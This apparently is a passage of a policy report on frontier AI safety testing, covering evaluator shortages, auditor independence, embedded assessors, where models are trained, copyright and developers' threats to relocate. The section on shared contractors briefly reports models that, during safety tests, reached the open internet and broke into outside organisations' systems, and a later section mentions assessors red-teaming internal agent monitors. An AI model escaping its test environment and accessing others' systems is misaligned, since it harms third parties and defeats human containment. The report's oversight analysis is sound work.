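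The present rules are closer to the voluntary case. The state laws do not make launch conditional on evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice excuses signatories that cannot find qualified evaluators, so a shortage weakens the requirement instead of blocking the launch. Counting delayed releases would therefore miss most of the harm, which comes from models that launch on time with little testing.

Some people want models to have to pass testing before release. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, compared testing frontier models with drug approval. In June 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the American centre. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had a business interest in this as well as real safety concerns,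 because compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies. A long queue would increase that advantage, since a company with several products can sell the others while one waits for approval.

David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The queue example supports his warning if officials make testing compulsory before they hire enough testers. The American centre has done fewer than 20 evaluations a year. It may be able to do more, but that total also includes models from companies that would not need its approval.

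### Whether testers affect where developers go

If a national agency tested domestic companies first, a developer would have some reason to move to that country. There is little evidence of this so far. AISI spends much of its effort on American models, and no developer had to move to London to have its models tested. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, but none from the American centre. The American centre may have reported its findings privately, so the system cards do not prove that it found nothing.

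The American centre has an official duty to support domestic companies. Its page at NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, lists the task to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download that model, so the centre could test it without Z.ai's help. If the United States made the centre's approval compulsory, a foreign developer might reasonably fear a longer wait than its American competitors would face.

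Foreign evaluators can get access if the developer agrees and its government doesn't object. AISI's early work on Mythos shows this is possible even for a model that most of the public could not use. Classified tests are much harder for foreign evaluators to join, and export controls on a model could exclude them altogether.

There is clearer evidence of evaluators moving towards developers than of the reverse. Apollo Research, which started in London, now has an office in San Francisco. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced another in Washington in response to growing interest from the US government. A developer with billions of dollars to spend has little reason to move its researchers when a much smaller evaluator will come to it.

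Evaluators can also advise or supply evidence to more than one government. The British and American institutes have agreed to share research and work together on testing. METR, an American organisation, has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on loss of control. The EU Code calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", a standard a British or American group could plausibly meet. A developer can therefore show the same report to several regulators.

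No government appears to have promised to accept another's test result in place of its own. This matters little while testing is mostly voluntary. If several countries each required models to pass their own tests before release, a developer would have to wait in a queue in each country and would have good reason to release first where the wait was shortest. The shortage of evaluators would then affect where and when customers get a model, but not where the developer trains it.

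### When several developers use the same contractor

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within about two weeks of each other that models had reached the open internet during safety tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) points out that all three disclosures named Irregular as the testing partner, and calls the company a single point of failure. An entry in OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular confirmed that Meta's incident had the same origin as the one Anthropic disclosed.

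The Next Web is right that a mistake by a shared contractor can affect several developers at once. Irregular would not tell The Record whether the flaw had affected other clients (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). But The Next Web goes too far when it concludes that the story was never about the models. The break-in at Hugging Face that July began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so replacing one contractor would not have prevented it.

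A short closure at a shared evaluator can cause months of delays. Suppose the team in the queue example receives 20 requests a year and closes for eight weeks to repair its systems. About three extra requests build up during the closure. The team can complete only six more evaluations a year than it receives, so it needs about six months to clear the backlog.

A shared evaluator can also miss the same danger in every model it tests. If three developers use the same set of hacking tests and those tests omit one kind of attack, all three may launch models that are good at that kind of attack. A second evaluator with its own methods would give some protection, but every model would then take up two teams' time.

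### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator whose income comes from developers has a reason not to upset them. Even if the evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result, a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

METR has accepted no money from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* says it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. But METR acknowledges that it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. If a developer withdrew this support, METR would have to pay for the computing or run smaller tests. Even with more donations, it would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

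In January 2026, Apollo Research changed from a charity-backed project into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. A developer could therefore buy Apollo's software while Apollo is assessing the developer's models. Apollo says it has adopted new governance rules to protect its mission. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to keep strict boundaries between such assessments and their other business.

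In other industries, rules on auditors' independence often treat a client as too important if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, each paying the same amount, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and more than ten to stay below 10%, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier auditors may need a higher limit or substantial work from other clients.

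Shares create a similar problem because many experts own stock in companies they used to work for. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. To avoid losing too many experts, they would let other team members keep any shares they disclose. They would also let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

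Government evaluators don't depend on developers' fees, but they can face political pressure. In June 2026 White House officials told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's new testing order. Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to two of those responsible (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

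Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money. Nobody has shown that officials changed a result. But if a result stays secret, a developer can't use it to satisfy a foreign regulator, and outside experts can't check it for mistakes.

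### Paying for more testers

The most direct remedy is to pay for more testers. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the American centre $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP estimates $84 million. If the five developers with testing agreements split that equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. In the example of a new model that adds $12.9 million a day, a developer would recover its share if the extra funding shortened the delay by two days.

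The United States has used such fees to speed up drug reviews. In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the number of reviewers had grown by 77% in eight years. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The FDA also agreed to deadlines, so the extra staff may not account for the whole improvement.

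Extra money would probably expand AI testing more slowly at first than it expanded drug review. Universities already trained many scientists who could learn to review drugs, but far fewer people know how to test a frontier model, and a sudden budget increase might mainly raise their salaries. A fee fixed by law would still be better than private contracts in one respect, because the developer would have to pay it whatever the tester found and could not choose a more lenient tester.

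### Setting standards without shrinking the supply

More evaluators are useful only if they do good work, and accreditation is meant to ensure that they do. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators earn certificates for particular skills and that an independent body inspect their audits and withdraw accreditation from evaluators whose work is inadequate. They modeled this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's advice.

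An accreditation requirement can make a shortage of evaluators worse if it takes effect before enough of them have qualified. This happened with medical devices in the EU, where most devices that carry more than a low risk need a certificate from an approved private certifier, called a notified body. The new Medical Device Regulation required certifiers to qualify again under stricter standards, and only about 20 had done so when it began to apply in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications but received only 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission.

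In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for many existing medical devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. Lawmakers did this so that hospitals would not lose products they relied on. They might do the same for an AI model that many businesses use, but a new model would be easier to hold back because it has no customers yet.

Lawmakers could avoid some of this for AI by checking how many evaluators have qualified before they make testing compulsory. They could also require yearly audits, as Illinois will from 2028, so that a shortage of auditors delays audit reports rather than model launches.

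Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential material and examine how the whole company manages risk. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level in the near term. Audits at that level would give the public better evidence than a few days of testing, but each would require more of the people who are already in short supply.

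### Working inside the developer

Embedded assessors work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own safety staff. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that the investigators at OpenAI could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

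The two groups later returned to OpenAI. METR reported in a review dated 22 October that one person from each had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. Repeated discoveries are good evidence that outsiders notice problems the company's own staff have missed. But the visits were short and covered a few systems, so they are weaker evidence about how well a permanent arrangement would work.

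Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting embedded assessors continuously, and Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but it could not remove findings that were merely embarrassing. Serious problems would go to the company's board or another oversight body.

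This would avoid much of the rush before a launch because the assessors would already know the systems and could begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, wrote on X that release is no longer the main point at which harm can begin, and the Hugging Face break-in supports his claim.

Assessors who stay with one company cannot test models elsewhere. A permanent team of three at each of six developers would occupy 18 experts full-time. Most would have to live near the developers' offices, which would make it harder for institutes in other countries to take part. Assessors could also become less willing to criticise people they work beside every day, so they would need to rotate between companies. The developer can still end the arrangement unless a law gives assessors a right to stay.

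### Accepting each other's results

Mutual recognition, in which governments accept each other's results, would shorten waits without adding testers, because fewer tests would be needed. Suppose three governments use the team from the queue example, and each requires its own test of the same eight models a year. The team receives 24 requests a year, and a result takes 26 weeks on average. If the governments shared one test of each model, the team would receive eight requests, and a result would take about 3 weeks.

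An error in the one shared test would then mislead all three governments, just as a contractor's mistake can affect several developers. Two independent tests of each model would reduce this risk. The team would have to split into two independent groups, but if their combined capacity stayed at 26, the queue would still be far shorter than with three tests. The formula gives a rough estimate of 5 weeks for 16 requests, though each smaller group would take longer to complete a test.

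## What decides where models are trained

A queue for testing can delay a model's release, but developers have to find chips, electricity and a building long before they have a model to test. These needs have concentrated frontier training in the United States, and the largest sites are in states with no frontier safety law. Electricity and money explain this pattern better than the laws do.

### Where the chips are

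Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, using customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. In *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the EU's 2025 share at less than 5%. They knew of no major AI chip site operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

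The five largest sites that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026 were all American.

| Site | State | Owner | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX, for xAI | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW |

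Of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list, 15 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. These five states do not include California, home to most of the big American developers, New York or Illinois. The counts are a rough guide because the list covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

It is hard to tell which sites train models and which only serve customers, because the same chips can do both and cloud companies often keep secret who rents a site and how much of it they rent. A site's size gives some indication, since a frontier training run needs very many chips working together, while a developer can serve customers from many smaller sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a 100 MW data centre too small for frontier training today.

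National totals therefore include a lot of computing that isn't used for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or social media recommendation systems. Figures that cover all kinds of data centres are an even worse guide to where frontier models are trained. Northern Virginia has nearly 12% of the capacity of the world's largest cloud data centres, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*, but none of the five sites in the table is there.

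Another approach is to add up the computing used to train known models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* does this with Epoch AI's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The paper assigns each model to its developer's country, so an American company's training run in Malaysia would count as American. The two approaches have different weaknesses, but both indicate that very little frontier training happens outside these two countries.

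### What a site costs and what differs between places

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion to build but only about $0.9 billion a year to run. Of the building cost, $26 billion goes on servers and networks, and $12 billion on the building, land and utility works. At $38 billion per gigawatt, Abilene has cost about $31 billion so far and New Carlisle about $39 billion.

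Chips are the largest expense, but they cost much the same everywhere, so permission to buy them matters more than their price. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which uses Chinese chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. However, according to Epoch AI's work on smuggling, Chinese customers may generally rent chips in data centres outside China if they pass certain checks. Export controls therefore give Chinese developers a direct reason to train abroad.

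Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre in each of ten countries for companies that can buy chips freely. They estimated that an American one would be worth roughly $10 billion, then changed one condition at a time.

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
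| A 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |
| For comparison: a hypothetical testing rule that costs $5 million a year for 12 years | $60 million |

The last row, which is not from their model, shows what a developer could save by moving if a state applied such a rule only to companies that trained there, which no state does. The cost of a delay grows with the size of the site, but the cost of the rule would not. At one gigawatt, about four days of delay would cost $60 million.

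Delay costs so much in the model because a new data centre could be earning nearly $200 million a month. This figure assumes customers keep paying high prices for computing. If those prices fell, electricity would matter more relative to speed. The authors call their conclusions tentative because much of the real data is confidential.

How quickly a site can start up depends mostly on access to electricity. The estimated time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The US figure assumes a state with favourable rules, such as Texas. Grid operators have long queues, and buyers of large transformers in North America wait more than two years on average. Some developers avoid part of the wait by running gas turbines on the site until the grid connection is ready. The first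 147 MW at Abilene took 13 months. The American company Colt took six years after buying the land to open a 100 MW data centre in Mumbai.

Few companies can pay for sites of this size. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use. The company that picks the site is therefore often not the developer that must comply with safety rules. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic needed chips that were ready to use, and xAI had already chosen Memphis for both sites.

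Wages and staff have little influence on the choice of training site, since engineers can run a training job from another state. India has much cheaper construction labour than the United States but ranks below it in the model because projects there take longer.

Security can matter a great deal in a few places. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in the model, but the estimate leaves out the war between the United States and Iran. Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi. In a scenario where a long war causes a year's delay and raises construction costs and insurance premiums, the Emirates would fall to sixth, about 8% behind the United States.

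### Texas pauses grid approvals

A rule can influence where companies build data centres if it applies to the site itself. In Texas, for example, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August 2026 of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's main grid and paused approvals until it was complete. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The grid's record peak demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. Many of the requests were probably speculative, and the head of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of the demand would never arrive.

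In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed issuing them in mid-November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT, the grid operator, was due to report on the audit by 10 December. The pause could last much longer, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa. KETR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that she promised during the campaign to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws.

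In the Carnegie model, a six-month delay costs a 100 MW site $353 million. A company with a similar site in Oklahoma would save money by building there instead if doing so added less than $353 million in other costs. Building elsewhere avoids the delay, but it would not exempt the company from a testing rule based on sales.

Companies can also avoid the pause without leaving Texas. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists the exemptions: sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power, and sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. In Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider starting up without ERCOT. Companies that proposed the largest data centres in the first half of 2026 already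 planned to generate all the power for them, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). The pause may therefore lead to more gas turbines in Texas as well as more data centres in other states.

Tax could add to the effect. A senior member of a Texas House committee said he expected to pass a full repeal of the state's sales tax exemption for data centres (Holland & Knight, in Mondaq's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026)). Any shift will take time to show, because a site chosen now will open in about two years.

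### Whether a testing rule has moved a training run

No frontier developer is widely known to have moved a training run because of a safety-testing rule, but this is only weak evidence that none has. Developers rarely disclose where a particular run takes place, and a company that avoided a state partly because of its safety law could truthfully give cheap power as the reason. The state laws are also too new for many siting decisions to have followed them.

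The dates show that SB 53 was not why companies put existing sites outside California. Abilene received its first chips in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed the law, and New Carlisle was running Amazon chips equivalent to about half a million Nvidia H100s before the law took effect. Companies could have expected such a law, but they could not have avoided it by moving chips alone.

Illinois may provide a better test after 2028, when its audit requirement begins. The test would be whether developers avoid the state and build new sites in Indiana or Iowa instead. A developer that trained in Indiana but sold in Illinois would still need the audit, so power or taxes would be a more likely reason for such a shift.

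### What polluting factories did

Economists have studied a similar question for decades and have far more data on it. They ask whether strict pollution rules drive factories to places with weaker ones. In *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995), Jaffe, Peterson, Portney and Stavins reviewed the early research and found little evidence of a large effect. For most industries, compliance costs were a small share of total costs.

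Later studies found clearer effects by following the same industries or places over time. The US Clean Air Act requires counties with dirty air to regulate factories more strictly than counties with clean air. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) estimated that polluting industries in the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987, compared with those in other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the cleaner counties, so the country lost fewer jobs overall.

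Effects across borders look smaller. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986 and found that rising pollution control costs explained about a tenth of the growth in trade for the average industry. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that American multinationals subject to the Clean Air Act increased their foreign assets by about 5%, but not especially in poor countries.

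*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) points out that the industries with the highest pollution costs are often the hardest to move. This helps explain why earlier averages showed so little effect. Cement is expensive to transport, so a cement works has to be near its customers and may stay put under a strict rule that would drive away a maker of lighter goods.

AI training is very mobile by this standard, because a developer can send a finished model across the world in hours. That suggests a larger effect than for cement. But safety testing takes a much smaller share of the largest developers' budgets than pollution control takes of a heavy polluter's. The more important difference is that a factory escapes a local pollution rule by moving, even if it keeps its old customers. The Texas pause is much more like those pollution rules than SB 53 is. Greenstone's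 results suggest that the pause would mostly send new sites to nearby states rather than abroad.

Economists can't repeat these studies for frontier AI because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas Greenstone had 1.75 million observations of individual plants.

### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright gives a developer a reason to choose where it trains, because each country's law applies to copying done there. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI in the British High Court in 2023. Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of pictures, including many of Getty's. Stability did not deny copying them but argued that none of the copying happened in the UK.

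Stability claimed that all its training computers were abroad, but the judge at first refused to dismiss this part of the case because some of the company's staff worked in Britain and might have downloaded pictures there (DLA Piper, 2025). Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* describes how Getty struggled to prove this from Stability's incomplete records. Stability's witnesses then testified fairly convincingly that the company had used only foreign cloud servers, and Getty dropped the claim before the end of the trial.

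The judgment of 4 November 2025 did not settle whether training a model on copyrighted pictures without permission is illegal in Britain. University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that developers can avoid British copyright law by training abroad. That is broadly right, but Mondaq adds that similar claims could still succeed with better evidence. A developer that rents chips in Texas would still be copying in Britain if its London staff collected and stored the training data.

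Getty also argued that the model itself was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the UK. The judge rejected this but allowed an appeal, which Getty was due to argue in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty won, a developer could be liable for offering a model's weights for download in Britain even if it had trained the model elsewhere. Training abroad would then protect developers of open-weight models much less. A company that keeps its weights on American servers and sells answers through an API could still argue that it had imported nothing.

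Japan and Singapore have made training easier through copyright exceptions. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let companies copy works for data analysis when the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings the works express, unless the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including for profit, if the company has lawful access to the material, and contracts cannot override this right. Britain's equivalent exception covers only non-commercial research.

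Copyright law does not seem to have strongly influenced where developers train. Japan and Singapore have permissive copyright rules for training, but none of the largest known sites is in either country. Singapore also stopped approving new data centres for several years from 2019 because of the power and land they use. Developers kept training in the United States although the law there was uncertain and the potential liability was large. Copyright can cost a developer far more than a testing rule. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay American authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, which is 300 times the $5 million a year that the hypothetical testing rule would cost. The settlement concerned how the company obtained the books rather than the training itself.

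The EU has tried to remove the copyright advantage of training abroad. Its copyright law lets owners refuse commercial data mining of their works. The AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for respecting these refusals, and recital 106 states that this duty applies wherever the model was trained. A recital is a weak basis for extending a duty, and a developer could argue that European copyright law does not govern copying outside the EU. But if courts accept the recital, developers that sell in Europe will have little copyright reason to train elsewhere.

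### Why Europe trains so few frontier models

The AI Act cannot explain much of Europe's small share of frontier training, although critics often blame European regulation for it. The United States already had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power in May 2025, three months before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Those duties also don't depend on where a developer trains its models.

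Comparisons between countries also count against the claim. Finland and Germany are both subject to the AI Act, yet the Carnegie model ranks Finland third and Germany last among its ten countries for attractiveness as a data centre location. The UK and Australia are outside the Act and also have little frontier training. If the Act were driving projects away, Europe's share of new projects should be falling. Uptime Intelligence found that the combined share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the power proposed for giant data centres rose from 14% in 2025 to 21% in the first half of 2026. The Gulf states may account for much of this rise, and companies never build some of what they propose.

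The Act could still have hurt European developers. An American company can build up sales at home before it enters Europe, but a French company usually finds its first customers in Europe and must follow the rules earlier. Investors may have preferred American companies for that reason, though this effect is hard to separate from the other reasons to invest in the United States.

European electricity prices are probably a minor factor, though they are also a common explanation. In the Carnegie model, paying twice the American price would reduce a site's value by only a little over 4%, while Germany's 18 extra months of waiting would reduce it by about 9%. Such delays come partly from regulation, because planning permission and grid access depend on official decisions, but weakening the AI Act would not shorten the queue for a German grid connection.

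Capital and cloud ownership explain more of the gap. The five companies that own most AI computing are American and began building at home. In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht compares the roughly 57,000 AI chips in all the EU's public supercomputers with about a million that Amazon was installing for Anthropic. The differences in chip speed are too small to offset the difference in numbers. He also recommends exemptions from copyright and data protection law for developers that expand in allied countries, so he regards some European rules as obstacles to training there.

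Europe's public plans have moved slowly. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its programme for large AI computing sites. A year later, construction had not started on any of the sites. The data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December.

Interfax's *Politico пишет, что Европа отказывается от создания передовых моделей ИИ* summarises an October 2026 Politico article, which reported that European politicians and technology executives were turning from building frontier models to using them well. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considered it wishful thinking to start a competitive European laboratory now. Mistral, the leading European developer, called giving up a strategic mistake because much of the profit goes to whoever builds the models. Both companies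 have a business interest, since Legora sells software that uses such models and Mistral makes them. In Interfax's account, they disagree about whether Europe can catch up and how far it should depend on foreign technology, and neither mentions safety testing.

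## Threats to leave, and whether a developer can leave

Safety rules have had little visible effect on where companies build data centres, but developers and their allies have warned several times that such rules would drive out the companies themselves. They gave most of these warnings while lawmakers could still change the draft rules.

### Europe in 2023 and California in 2024

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that the draft would be "overregulating". He said OpenAI would try to comply, but if it couldn't, "we will cease operations". Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after Altman's first remarks, he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*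 (2023).

OpenAI stayed, and in the summer of 2025 it announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom that OpenAI was the first American AI company to do so. But lawmakers had changed the Act since Altman's remark, so this doesn't show that OpenAI would have accepted the 2023 draft.

The next warning concerned SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed duties on developers before they began training. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Kwon predicted that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not write that OpenAI itself would leave. He also endorsed a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions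 or simply not release models in California".

Some of these outcomes would have helped a company much more than others. Incorporating elsewhere would have changed little, since OpenAI was already a Delaware corporation. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener described the idea that companies would flee as a "tired argument", because the bill would still apply to any business that offered its services to Californians. He was right about moving a head office, but he didn't address Lofgren's second possibility there. A company that stopped offering its models in California might have avoided some of the duties, but it would have lost its customers in the state.

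Kwon also argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Its arrangements with developers were voluntary at the time, so in practice he was arguing for lighter rules.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Because of the veto, nobody found out whether the engineers and entrepreneurs would have left if the bill had become law.

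A company's warning that it will leave is poor evidence of what it will do, because such warnings are easy to make. Suppose a warning letter has a 2% chance of stopping a rule that would cost the company $50 million a year. The letter is then worth an average of $1 million a year to the company, even if the company would never have left. The warning could still be sincere, but lawmakers can't tell from the letter alone.

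### After the state laws passed

By August 2025, when California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI had softened its tone. Lehane asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or a testing agreement with the federal government. He warned of departures only by smaller companies, which he feared might face "a liability regime that pushes them out of California".

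A more serious threat followed a few weeks later, over a corporate restructuring rather than safety testing. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company, and $19 billion of promised investment depended on the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have sued to stop it. OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving the state if California obstructed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

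Altman later told Bonta on a call that he would neither leave nor sue if Bonta blocked the change, according to Asianet Newsable, which also relays the Journal's reporting. The two sides signed an agreement on 27 October 2025, about a month after Newsom signed SB 53. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI keeps both its non-profit and its commercial company headquartered in California.

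The promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law, so the directors could argue that those duties required a move. The non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move either headquarters, but the agreement doesn't give him an explicit veto. It also doesn't restrict where OpenAI trains its models.

Still, OpenAI already knew what SB 53 would require when it made this promise, and it would have had a reason to resist if it had expected the law to be very expensive. But the restructuring was worth so much that OpenAI might have accepted a fairly costly law in exchange. The agreement therefore shows only that the burden of SB 53 was small compared with $19 billion.

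No frontier developer is publicly known to have left California, New York or Illinois because of their frontier laws. This is weak evidence for New York and Illinois, where the laws' requirements have not yet taken effect. By June 2026 OpenAI was itself calling for mandatory federal testing. In September the three laws' sponsors asked developers to go further and agree to slow the development of more powerful models, with independent checks, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. This suggests the sponsors weren't very worried that asking for more would drive companies away.

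### Whether a developer could leave the United States

Any developer willing to lose some staff can move from California to Texas. It would keep its banks, investors and cloud contracts and would not have to export anything, so the move would be far easier than moving abroad.

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop a company from moving abroad to escape the American government's influence entirely, and probably would. A company might want to leave because of strict federal safety rules or a political dispute. It couldn't keep renting American computing power, because the government could make the cloud provider cut it off, so it would have to take its chips, money, model weights and staff abroad.

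Two existing powers cover most of this list, and the president can use both without a vote in Congress. The Export Administration Regulations control advanced chips. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

| What would have to move | How the government could stop it | Where that power is weaker |
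|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export rules, which apply even if a company only moves its own chips | Chips already in other countries |
| Money | Freezing assets or blocking transfers under IEEPA | Employees' private savings |
| Model weights | Blocking the transfer under IEEPA | Needs a presidential order first |
| Staff | No direct power in Redwood's argument | People can leave and work for a foreign company |

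A frontier developer could hardly leave in secret. It would have to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand, and the banks and shipping companies that helped it would also be breaking the law.

A developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad with whichever employees agreed to come. Redwood thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. To replace its chips, it would need manufacturers that rely on American equipment and software. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer. Its researchers would remember a lot about how they built their models, but probably not enough to catch up with rivals that still had their weights and data centres.

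The last premise is that the government would use these powers. Redwood notes that officials threatened to cut Anthropic off from all defence contracts merely for disputing the terms on which the Pentagon could use its models, so they would presumably react more harshly to a company that left. Republicans and Democrats also both treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. Redwood expects the government to block even a move to an ally, and notes that the United States has used sanctions to make European companies stop dealing with Iran.

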